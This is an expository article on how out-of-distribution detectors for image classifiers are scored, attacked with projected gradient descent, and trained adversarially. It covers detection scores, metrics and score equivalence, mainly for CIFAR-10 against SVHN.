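# Matching adversarial attacks and training to the score an out-of-distribution detector uses

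## Out-of-distribution detectors and the attacks on them

An image classifier assigns every picture to one of a fixed list of classes, even if the picture shows something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of catching such pictures before anyone acts on the label. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD), or outliers. A detector computes one number per input, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. The score comes from a neural network, and a change to a picture too small for a person to notice can change the score a lot. An attacker can therefore get an outlier accepted or an ID picture rejected.

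Two public datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, serve as a running example. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as automobiles, trucks and horses, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN contains colour images of house numbers at the same size. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no class for digits, so CIFAR-10 test images serve as the normal inputs and SVHN images as the outliers. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) lists SVHN as "far" OOD for CIFAR-10, since it differs in both appearance and subject, and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects, as "near". Far outliers are typically easier to detect, so this is one of the easier pairings.

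### From logits to a detection score

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier gives each class a positive probability, with the probabilities summing to one, and the class with the largest becomes the label. No probability is set aside for inputs that belong to none of the classes. If a classifier has ten classes and none is for digits, it still divides the full probability among those ten when shown a photograph of a house number 4, and may well label it "truck".

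A classifier's highest class probability tends to be lower on outliers than on normal images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore proposed using it as a detection score, now usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). By itself, the MSP is a poor measure of confidence. The paper's CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of scenes an average MSP of 72%, and a classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise 91%. But a detector only needs normal images to score higher than outliers, and they mostly did.

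The detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise flags it as OOD. With ten classes, the MSP lies between 0.1 and 1, so $\tau$ might be 0.8. Some papers define the score the other way round, with high values for outliers. Multiplying the score and the threshold by −1 and reversing the comparison changes none of the decisions. Below, a higher score always means "more in-distribution". Instead of the MSP, other detectors use an energy score computed from the logits, an extra background class for outliers, or a likelihood ratio between two densities.

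### How to tell a good detector from a bad one

Moving the threshold $\tau$ reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so a fair comparison of detectors has to set the threshold by a common rule or use a metric that doesn't depend on it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used the false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), counting in-distribution images as positives. For example, with 1,000 in-distribution images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 outliers from SVHN, if $\tau$ is lowered until 950 of the CIFAR-10 images pass and 120 of the SVHN images pass too, the FPR95 is 12%. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead counted outliers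 as positives, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the chance that a random normal input scores above a random outlier. For example, if three normal images (from CIFAR-10) score 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two outliers (house numbers) score 0.70 and 0.40, there are six pairs. The normal image scores higher in all but one of them (0.60 against 0.70), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector ranks outliers above normal images more often than not, which rarely happens by accident but is what an attacker wants. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same whichever class is called positive, provided the sign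 of the score is flipped along with the label.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores, such as taking the logarithm of the MSP, preserves that order and gives the same detector if the threshold is transformed in the same way. Robust AUROC is AUROC measured after an attacker has altered the inputs.

### Two directions of attack, and a budget

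An attacker can alter an OOD input so that the detector accepts it (OOD→ID) or an ID input so that the detector rejects it (ID→OOD). Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, illustrate both with road signs. In the OOD→ID attack, the detector accepts an altered image of a mailbox, the classifier labels it a stop sign, and the car acts on that label. In the ID→OOD attack, the detector rejects an altered image of a real stop sign, and the car fails to stop. In the running case, the OOD→ID attacker raises the score of a house number above $\tau$, and the ID→OOD attacker lowers the score of a horse below it.

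Without a limit on the change, an attack would be trivial, since it could replace a whole picture of a 4 with a picture of a horse. The usual limit is an $L_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, which caps the change to each pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 such values, each on a scale from 0 to 255 that is commonly rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range, as long as the result is still a valid image. The budget is a proxy for keeping the picture's meaning intact, since a slightly altered picture of a horse still shows a horse and is still in-distribution. People disagree about how large the budget should be. Chen and colleagues demonstrated their attacks with 1/255, whereas Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues argue in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) that 8/255 does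 not visibly change a CIFAR-10 image either, and that defences should be tested against it.

Within the budget, the attacker has to find a perturbation $\delta$ that moves the score as far as possible. The standard tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which assumes a white-box attacker, one who knows the network's weights. Let $J$ be whatever quantity the attacker wants to increase. For an attack aimed at the detection score, $J = S$ when the input is an outlier and $J = -S$ when it is a normal image. PGD then runs as follows:

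1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid range, back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection,

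$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{(t)})\right)\right)$$

With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a value that started at 100 and is now at 107 would move to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. A value that started at 252 can go no higher than 255. The steps must be large enough, or numerous enough, to use the budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues set $\alpha = 2.5\,\varepsilon/N$ for $N$ steps, so a value could travel 2.5 times the budget in total, whatever $N$ is. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) evaluates with 40 steps of 0.5/255 at a budget of 8/255, which is also 2.5 times the budget in total.

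PGD is a local search, so it can miss the worst-case perturbation. To test how much this matters, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different perturbations with very similar values of the classification loss. This is reassuring for attacks on that loss, but a detection score is a different function of the pixels, and the same result may not hold for it. An attack on a detector shows only that its worst case is at least as bad as what the attack found.

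### Attacking both sides at once

An evaluation can perturb the normal images, the outliers, or both. Perturbing both is never easier for the detector, because the attacker can still do anything that was possible with one side alone. The AUROC measures how often the detector scores a normal image above an outlier. Suppose a normal image of a horse scores 0.90, an outlier image of a house number scores 0.70, and a perturbation can shift either score by 0.15. Lowering only the horse's score to 0.75, or raising only the house number's to 0.85, leaves the pair correctly ranked. If the attacker does both, the house number scores higher and the ranking is wrong. Two perturbations can together close a gap that neither closes alone, which is why Azizmalayeri and colleagues describe the budget as effectively doubled.

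At a fixed threshold $\tau$, an attack only has to move each image's score across $\tau$. Chen and colleagues define the detector's worst-case error as the unweighted average of two rates: the share of normal images that some allowed perturbation makes the detector reject, and the share of outliers that some allowed perturbation makes it accept. A detector can keep one rate low by accepting nearly everything or nearly nothing, so it is useful only if both are low.

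### Training against attacks

The main defence is adversarial training, which puts an attacker inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label, and $L$ for the loss, normally the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$. The inner maximisation is an attack that holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image in the batch to find a perturbation with a high loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the weight update uses the perturbed images instead of the originals. The attack then starts again on the next batch with the new weights. The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven steps of 2 levels each within a budget of 8, so every weight update needs seven extra gradient computations.

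The worst perturbation changes when the weights change, so it isn't obvious that this alternation works. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient taken at the inner maximum is a valid descent direction for the whole problem. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds the maximum only approximately, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice.

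All this concerns labelled images. Outliers have no correct label among the $K$ classes, so the training loss needs another target for them. Outlier exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, supplies one. During training the network also sees images from an auxiliary set of outliers, and the loss rewards it for spreading its probability evenly over the classes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right]$$

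The second term is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the softmax output. With ten classes it is smallest, about 2.30, when every class gets 0.1. An output with 0.91 on one class and 0.01 on each of the others gives about 4.15. Training therefore pulls the MSP on outliers down towards 0.1. For vision tasks they set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Their auxiliary images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large dataset scraped from the web, from which they removed every CIFAR picture. They tested on outliers from separate datasets. They hoped that what the network learns from one set of outliers would carry over to others, and on unattacked images it largely did. The average AUROC of the MSP detector for CIFAR-10 rose from 89.3% to 97.8%.

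Chen and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called ALOE. It keeps both terms of the outlier-exposure loss and adds an inner search to each. One search perturbs normal images to increase the label loss, and the other perturbs auxiliary outliers to make the output less uniform.

### Which quantity to optimise

PGD maximises whatever objective $J$ it is given, so a strong attack on the classifier can fail against the detector. For example, PGD might maximise the label loss on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. If the cat's probability falls to 0.001 and nearly all the rest goes to "dog", the loss is about 6.9. A uniform output gives only 2.3, so maximising the loss favours a confident "dog". The label is now wrong, but the MSP is close to 1 and the detector accepts the picture. An ID→OOD attack needs a flat output, in which "cat" may still narrowly have the highest probability. ALOE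 has this mismatch. On normal images, its training search maximises the label loss, while the attack that Chen and colleagues use to test MSP detectors pushes the output towards uniform.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that the attack has to change when the detector changes, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier studies of defences for attacking the classifier and then reporting results for the detector. The choice of attack also depends on what the attacker wants. *TriScore* (2026) assumes an attacker who wants a wrong label that nobody flags, so it tests its detector with an objective that increases the classification loss on normal images while steering the detection score towards acceptance.

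Two questions remain, and answering the first does not settle the second. Which quantity should an attack optimise when it is used to test a detector? And should the inner search in adversarial training optimise that same quantity?

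## Identifying the score a detector uses

An attack on a detector must target the score that the detector compares with its threshold, and the method's name does not always identify that score. A classifier with a background class supports at least three different scores, while methods with different names and training losses can rank inputs the same way. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) studied methods that train on outliers. For each method, they derived the score that a perfectly trained model would compute, and checked which of those scores give the same ranking.

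### When two scores are equivalent

Bitterwolf and colleagues call two scores equivalent if they have the same AUROC for every possible pair of in- and out-distributions. They prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such a function preserves the order of the images, so the AUROC stays the same. For the converse, suppose that one score is higher for a certain horse than for a certain house number, and the other score is higher for the house number. If the in-distribution always produces that horse and the out-distribution always produces that house number, the AUROC is 100% under the first score and 0% under the second. Equivalent scores also have the same false positive rate at any fixed true positive rate, so their FPR95 is the same too.

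This definition is demanding because two scores can have nearly the same AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and still order some pairs of images differently. An attacker can search for such pairs even though a test set may contain very few.

### The likelihood ratio and the binary discriminator

Let $p(x|i)$ be the density of an input under the in-distribution and $p(x|o)$ its density under the outliers used in training. A binary discriminator learns to tell samples of the two apart. If normal images and outliers make up shares $p(i)$ and $p(o)$ of the training data, a discriminator that minimises the expected cross-entropy outputs the posterior probability that $x$ is in-distribution, which by Bayes' rule is

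$$p(i|x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x)+\lambda}, \qquad r(x) = \frac{p(x|i)}{p(x|o)}, \quad \lambda = \frac{p(o)}{p(i)}$$

The right-hand side increases strictly with the likelihood ratio $r$, so an ideal discriminator ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio, whatever the proportion of outliers in the training data. Suppose one image is four times as likely under the in-distribution as under the outliers, and another is equally likely under both. If the training data contains equal numbers of normal images and outliers, the discriminator gives the two images scores of 0.8 and 0.5. With twice as many outliers as normal images, the scores fall to 0.67 and 0.33, but their order stays the same.

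The discriminator's log-odds, $\log \frac{p(i|x)}{1-p(i|x)}$, equal $\log r(x) - \log\lambda$, the log likelihood ratio plus a constant. This form will be useful for the background class.

### Density alone, and the likelihood-ratio method

An older method uses no outliers. It fits a generative model to the in-distribution images and uses the model's density $p(x|i)$ as the score. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this score equals the likelihood ratio against uniform noise when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, because the noise then has density 1 everywhere. A perfect density model of CIFAR-10 therefore ranks images in the same order as a perfect discriminator between CIFAR-10 and uniform noise. Telling CIFAR-10 images from noise is easy, and there is little reason to expect a model that can do it to also separate them from images of house numbers.

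In practice, density can fail badly as a score. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on CIFAR-10. Using the model's likelihood as the score gave an AUROC of 0.095 against SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, so a random SVHN image had a higher likelihood than a random CIFAR-10 image about nine times in ten.

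They blamed the background. Suppose that an image splits into a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which carries what is specific to the training data, and that the two are independent. The log-likelihood is then the sum of a background term and a semantic term, and the background term can dominate. Their remedy is a second model $p_{\theta_0}$ with the same architecture. They train it on corrupted copies of the normal images, in which each pixel has a fixed chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of changing to a random other value. The corruption wrecks the objects but leaves the general statistics, and the detector scores an input by the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

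$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)} \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S)$$

The background terms cancel if both models capture the background equally well. The AUROC on SVHN rose to 0.931. It rose from 0.089 to 0.994 with clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) as the normal data and handwritten digits (MNIST) as the outliers, and from 0.626 to 0.755 on DNA sequences from unfamiliar bacteria. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) lists the drawbacks as an extra model to train, two settings to choose (the corruption rate and a penalty on the weights), and the assumption that both models capture the background equally well.

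*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains the improvement without splitting images into parts. The average log-likelihood of inputs from a distribution $Q$ under a model $P$ is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) - H(Q)$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $Q$ is from $P$ and $H(Q)$ is the entropy of the inputs. Simple images have low entropy, so they can have a high average log-likelihood even when $Q$ is far from $P$. Subtracting the log-likelihood under a second model removes $H(Q)$, which appears in both averages.

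The ideal version of this method acts as a discriminator between normal images and corrupted normal images. Ren and colleagues also trained such a discriminator directly, using the same kind of corruption. On Fashion-MNIST versus MNIST, it reached an AUROC of only 0.455, compared with 0.994 for the ratio of the two generative models. They suggest that the features it learned were useful for spotting corrupted pixels but little else.

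Bitterwolf and colleagues did not reproduce the published result for the likelihood ratio. Using Ren and colleagues' code and settings, they got an AUROC of 12.57% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with the published 93.1%. A discriminator they trained on the same corruption got 55.07%. Across eight sets of outliers, the ratio averaged 64.77% and the discriminator 58.81%, and they consider neither reliable.

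Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the likelihood from a density model, PixelCNN++, with the score from a discriminator trained against uniform noise. The ideal scores are equivalent, and both models separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly. On SVHN, however, the likelihood had an AUROC of 7.14% and the discriminator 71.22%. Uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph, so the training data hardly constrain either model on photographs of unfamiliar things, and Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences there to chance. A trained model's score can evidently be far from the ideal score it is meant to estimate.

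### Three scores once there are class labels

A classifier also estimates $p(k|x,i)$, the probability of class $k$ given that $x$ is in-distribution. We call the largest of these $K$ probabilities $m$. An input can closely resemble CIFAR-10 images without clearly belonging to one class ($p(i|x)$ high, $m$ low). It can also look nothing like CIFAR-10 images but resemble a truck far more than any other class ($p(i|x)$ low, $m$ high). The scores below combine $p(i|x)$ and $m$ in different ways.

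A classifier with a background class puts all training outliers in class $K+1$. If it is ideal, it gives that class the probability $1-p(i|x)$ and each real class $k$ the probability $p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i)$. One natural score is everything outside the background class:

$$s_1(x) = 1 - p_{K+1}(x) = p(i|x)$$

Another is the highest probability among the real classes, which is the MSP with the background class left out of the maximum:

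$$s_2(x) = \max_{k\le K}\, p_k(x) = p(i|x)\,m$$

Outlier exposure has no background class. It trains the $K$ class probabilities to be flat on outliers, so its score takes slightly more work. Consider one particular input $x$. In training it counts as a normal image with weight $p(i|x)$, and the target is then its class. It counts as an outlier with weight $1-p(i|x)$, and the target is then $1/K$ for every class. (The weight $\lambda$ on the outlier term of the loss plays the part of $p(o)/p(i)$.) The expected cross-entropy is smallest when the output equals the average target:

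$$p_k(x) = p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

The detector uses the largest of these:

$$s_3(x) = p(i|x)\left(m - \frac{1}{K}\right) + \frac{1}{K}$$

So outlier exposure implicitly trains a discriminator, although its loss contains no explicit one, and mixes the discriminator's output with the classifier's confidence. The two cannot be separated afterwards. With ten classes, an MSP of 0.55 could come from a picture that is certainly from CIFAR-10 but whose class is doubtful ($p(i|x)=1$, $m=0.55$), or from one that may not be from CIFAR-10 but whose class would be certain if it were ($p(i|x)=0.5$, $m=1$). A background-class network keeps the two quantities separate, and any of the three scores can be computed from its output.

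No two of these scores are equivalent. The table has four inputs to a ten-class problem.

| Input | $p(i\mid x)$ | $m$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.253 |

B looks more like a normal image than A does, so $s_1$ ranks B higher. A has the clearer class, so $s_2$ ranks A higher. C and D differ much more: C is almost certainly in-distribution, but the classifier is very uncertain about its class, whereas D is probably an outlier with an obvious class. C scores slightly higher than D under $s_2$ and clearly lower under $s_3$.

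$s_2$ and $s_3$ can order a pair of inputs differently only if the inputs' $s_2$ values are less than $1/K$ apart, because $s_3 = s_2 + (1-s_1)/K$ and the added term lies between 0 and $1/K$. This limit is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for CIFAR-100. The disagreement between $s_1$ and $s_2$ has no such limit.

The small difference matters in some problems, and Bitterwolf and colleagues invent one. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin from a photograph of one side. One side differs by country and the other is common to all. On the common side, the best possible classifier gives every country probability $1/K$, so $m = 1/K$ and $s_3 = 1/K$, even if the picture obviously shows a coin. If the training outliers are poker chips, they also get $s_3 = 1/K$, so no threshold on $s_3$ can separate them from the common sides. An ideal background-class model can separate them with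 $s_1$ or $s_2$, because the common sides get $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 1/K$, while the chips get 0 for both.

The mix of training data also matters more here than for the likelihood ratio, because changing $\lambda$ can change the order of inputs under $s_2$ but not under $s_1$. For example, if one input has $r=4$ and $m=0.6$ and another has $r=1$ and $m=0.9$, their $s_2$ values are 0.48 and 0.45 with $\lambda=1$. With $\lambda=0.1$ they are 0.59 and 0.82, so the order flips. Two detectors with the same architecture, data and scoring rule can therefore have different ideal rankings if their outlier losses are weighted differently.

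### The energy score

The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the class logits:

$$-E(x) = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for the MSP. The logarithm of the MSP equals the largest logit minus the log-sum-exp, so the MSP depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities but raises the energy score by 5. Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits carries information that the MSP discards. In one example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number have MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

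What the energy score estimates depends on how the classifier was trained. Liu and colleagues argue that the score aligns with the density of the input, because cross-entropy training raises the logit of the true class on normal images and that logit dominates the log-sum-exp. But the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine the overall level of the logits. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, object that scores taken from ordinary classifiers generally cannot be rigorously interpreted as likelihoods. They derive a log-sum-exp score that equals, up to scaling and a constant, the log density of the network's internal representation of an image rather than of the image itself. Their result assumes a much more restrictive model, in which every representation has length one, each class forms a cluster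 of a specified shape on the resulting sphere, and all classes are equally common.

With outliers in training the situation is clearer. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the classifier with an extra loss that penalises normal images with an energy above a margin $E_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with an energy below a higher margin $E_{\text{out}}$. Both penalties are squared. For an input that is in-distribution with probability $p(i|x)$, the best energy between the margins minimises

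$$p(i|x)\,(E - E_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p(i|x))\,(E_{\text{out}} - E)^2$$

The minimum is at the weighted average of the two margins, so the ideal score is

$$-E^*(x) = p(i|x)\,(E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}) - E_{\text{out}}$$

With margins of −23 for normal images and −5 for outliers, the score ranges from 5 to 23, and an input with $p(i|x)=0.5$ gets 14. The score increases linearly with $p(i|x)$, so it is equivalent to $s_1$. Bitterwolf and colleagues also show that, in the ideal case, the energy can be set this way without harming the classifier, since adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

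In Liu and colleagues' own tests on unattacked images, the energy score outperformed the MSP for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers, with an average FPR95 over six outlier datasets of 33.01% against 51.04%. The gain was not uniform, since on SVHN the FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59% but the AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%. After fine-tuning on outliers, the energy score's average FPR95 was 3.32%, against 8.53% for outlier exposure.

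### The log-odds of a background-class model

In a background-class network the extra class has a logit of its own, $b(x)$. The softmax gives

$$s_1(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)} + e^{b(x)}}$$

Divide this by $1-s_1$, the probability of the background class, and take the logarithm:

$$\log\frac{s_1(x)}{1-s_1(x)} = \log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k(x)} - b(x)$$

The log-odds increase strictly with $s_1$, so the two are exactly equivalent for any network, however badly trained. The first term on the right is the energy score of the $K$ class logits, so the detector's score is that energy score minus the background logit.

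If $b$ is the same constant for every input, subtracting it does not change how the detector ranks inputs, so the ranking is the same as the energy score's. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) has an example. It gives a classifier an extra class for images made by a generator and points out that a softmax over $K+1$ logits has one more output than it needs, because subtracting the same function of $x$ from every logit changes no probability. The extra logit can therefore be fixed at zero. The probability that an image is real is then $Z/(Z+1)$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials of the other $K$ logits, and $\log Z$ is the energy score.

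If the network learns $b(x)$ as an output, the detector's score depends on the energy score of the class logits minus $b(x)$. Suppose one input has an energy score of 8 and a background logit of 6, and another has 5 and 1. Their log-odds are 2 and 4, which give $s_1$ values of about 0.88 and 0.98, so the detector ranks the second input higher even though the first has the higher energy score. For an ideal network, the difference equals $\log r(x) - \log\lambda$, the log likelihood ratio plus a constant. The energy score alone has no such meaning, because adding the same amount to all $K+1$ logits shifts it without changing any probability. An attack on this detector therefore has to account for both the energy score and $b(x)$.

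### Results on unattacked images

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters in trained networks. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as normal data and about nine million photographs from the public OpenImages collection, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, as training outliers. They trained the background-class and outlier-exposure networks with the same architecture, data augmentation and schedule, but made the energy detector by fine-tuning an ordinary classifier for ten epochs. The test outliers were SVHN, photographs of classrooms, two kinds of noise, 80 Million Tiny Images, the other CIFAR dataset (CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 and the reverse) and, for CIFAR-10 only, celebrity faces. The table gives FPR95 in per cent, so lower is better.

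| Detector and score | CIFAR-10: mean | SVHN | Other CIFAR | CIFAR-100: mean | SVHN | Other CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 53.01 | 47.87 | 60.43 | 67.57 | 75.50 | 80.55 |
| Energy, fine-tuned ($s_1$) | 18.59 | 10.39 | 65.60 | 35.91 | 39.48 | 92.76 |
| Outlier exposure ($s_3$) | 15.20 | 9.58 | 54.05 | 35.03 | 47.36 | 84.64 |
| Background class, $s_1$ | 18.83 | 2.36 | 72.00 | 31.14 | 11.58 | 93.94 |
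| Background class, $s_2$ | 16.52 | 7.51 | 55.16 | 33.32 | 37.06 | 84.50 |
| Background class, $s_3$ | 16.63 | 7.69 | 55.19 | 33.36 | 37.27 | 84.51 |

The last three rows come from the same network for each dataset, so only the scoring rule differs. Scores $s_2$ and $s_3$ perform almost identically, as expected from the $1/K$ limit. The choice between $s_1$ and $s_2$ matters much more, but which is better depends on the outliers. $s_1$ is much better on house numbers but much worse on the other CIFAR dataset, where it is worse even than the MSP of a classifier that never saw an outlier. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute this to $s_2$ using class information, which makes it depend less on which outliers the network saw in training.

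The means average over easy and hard test sets. For CIFAR-10, every background-class score makes almost no errors on classrooms and noise, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny Images account for nearly all of the 18.83% mean under $s_1$. A different selection of test sets or a different metric could reverse the ranking. For CIFAR-100, $s_1$ has the best mean FPR95 in the table, but its mean AUROC is 88.41%, against 90.47% for $s_2$.

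The difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$ holds across training runs. Over five random seeds, the CIFAR-10 means were 19.18% for $s_1$, 15.96% for $s_2$ and 15.99% for $s_3$, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.6 points. For CIFAR-100, the means were 31.12%, 35.54% and 35.64%, and the standard deviations for $s_2$ and $s_3$ were about two points. However, the difference depends on the training outliers. When Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, the three CIFAR-10 means were 7.47%, 7.42% and 7.49%. With SVHN as the training outliers, the background-class network separated SVHN perfectly with $s_1$ but did badly on almost everything else, with means of 54.31%, 62.98% and 63.08%.

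How a network estimates a score can matter as much as which score it estimates. A discriminator trained on its own had a mean FPR95 of 23.49% on CIFAR-10, while one that shared all but its last layer with a classifier had 19.56%, although the ideal score for both is $p(i|x)$. A classifier with a background class averaged 19.29% with $s_1$, 19.58% with $s_2$ and 19.62% with $s_3$ over five combinations of normal data and training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that no choice is clearly best, and recommend $s_2$ as the safest when the outliers are unknown.

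### Equivalence and robustness

None of these experiments involved an attacker, and the equivalences only partly carry over to attacks. Two scores computed from one network and linked by a strictly increasing function, such as $s_1$ and its log-odds, agree on every input, including every perturbed one, so they have the same worst case. An energy-trained network and a background-class network, however, only estimate the same $p(i|x)$. The training loss rewards accurate estimates where there are training samples, and ordinary training never samples the region where an adversarially perturbed house number lies. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) warns that deep networks meant to estimate a density ratio tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, especially on adversarially constructed inputs. A robustness figure for one detector is therefore little evidence about the robustness of another detector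 with the same ideal score.

The formulas don't settle which score is hardest to attack, either. To get an outlier accepted under $s_2$, the attacker needs both a high $p(i|x)$ and a confident class prediction, which seems harder than attacking $s_1$. But to get a normal image rejected, the attacker only needs to lower one of the two. An attacker who cannot make a horse look like an outlier may still be able to make the classifier unsure whether it is a horse or a dog.

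## Building an attack on the detector's own score

An attacker who knows the score $S$ can attack it most directly by using it as the objective for PGD. If the attacker could solve the optimisation exactly, no other objective would succeed more often. But PGD only approximates the solution, so how the attacker writes $S$ before differentiating it can also affect the result.

### Why no objective beats the own score at the exact optimum

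Suppose an attacker wants a detector to accept an outlier and has no other goal. A successful perturbation exists exactly when the highest score within the budget reaches the threshold:

$$\text{some allowed } \delta \text{ gives } S(x+\delta)\ge\tau \iff \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} S(x+\delta)\ge\tau$$

The perturbation that maximises the score therefore succeeds whenever any perturbation does. The attacker doesn't need to know $\tau$, because the same perturbation is best for every threshold. For a normal image, the perturbation that minimises the score has the same property.

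Giving every outlier its highest reachable score and every normal image its lowest also produces the lowest AUROC possible within the attack budget. If the detector still scores a normal image above an outlier under this attack, it would do so under any other attack with the same budget. The logarithm of the MSP is as good an objective as the MSP, because a strictly increasing function of the score reaches its maximum at the same perturbation.

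A proxy attack has no such guarantee, even with a perfect optimiser. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack. They broke thirteen published defences and list inconsistent losses as a theme in five. Cross-entropy can be inconsistent even when the aim is only to change a label. With three classes, if the true class has probability 0.34 and the others have 0.33 each, the image keeps its label and the loss is 1.08. If the true class has 0.40 and one wrong class has 0.60, the label changes, but the loss is only 0.92. An exact maximiser of the cross-entropy would choose the first output and fail. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) point to a loss without this defect, the largest wrong logit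 minus the true logit. Its maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists. The detection score has the same role in an attack on a detector.

### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to the exact maximum of the score, but PGD finds local maxima. Suppose the highest reachable score for some outlier is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.60. PGD on the score may stop at a local maximum of 0.55 and fail, while PGD on a proxy with a smoother surface reaches an image with a detector score of 0.70 and succeeds.

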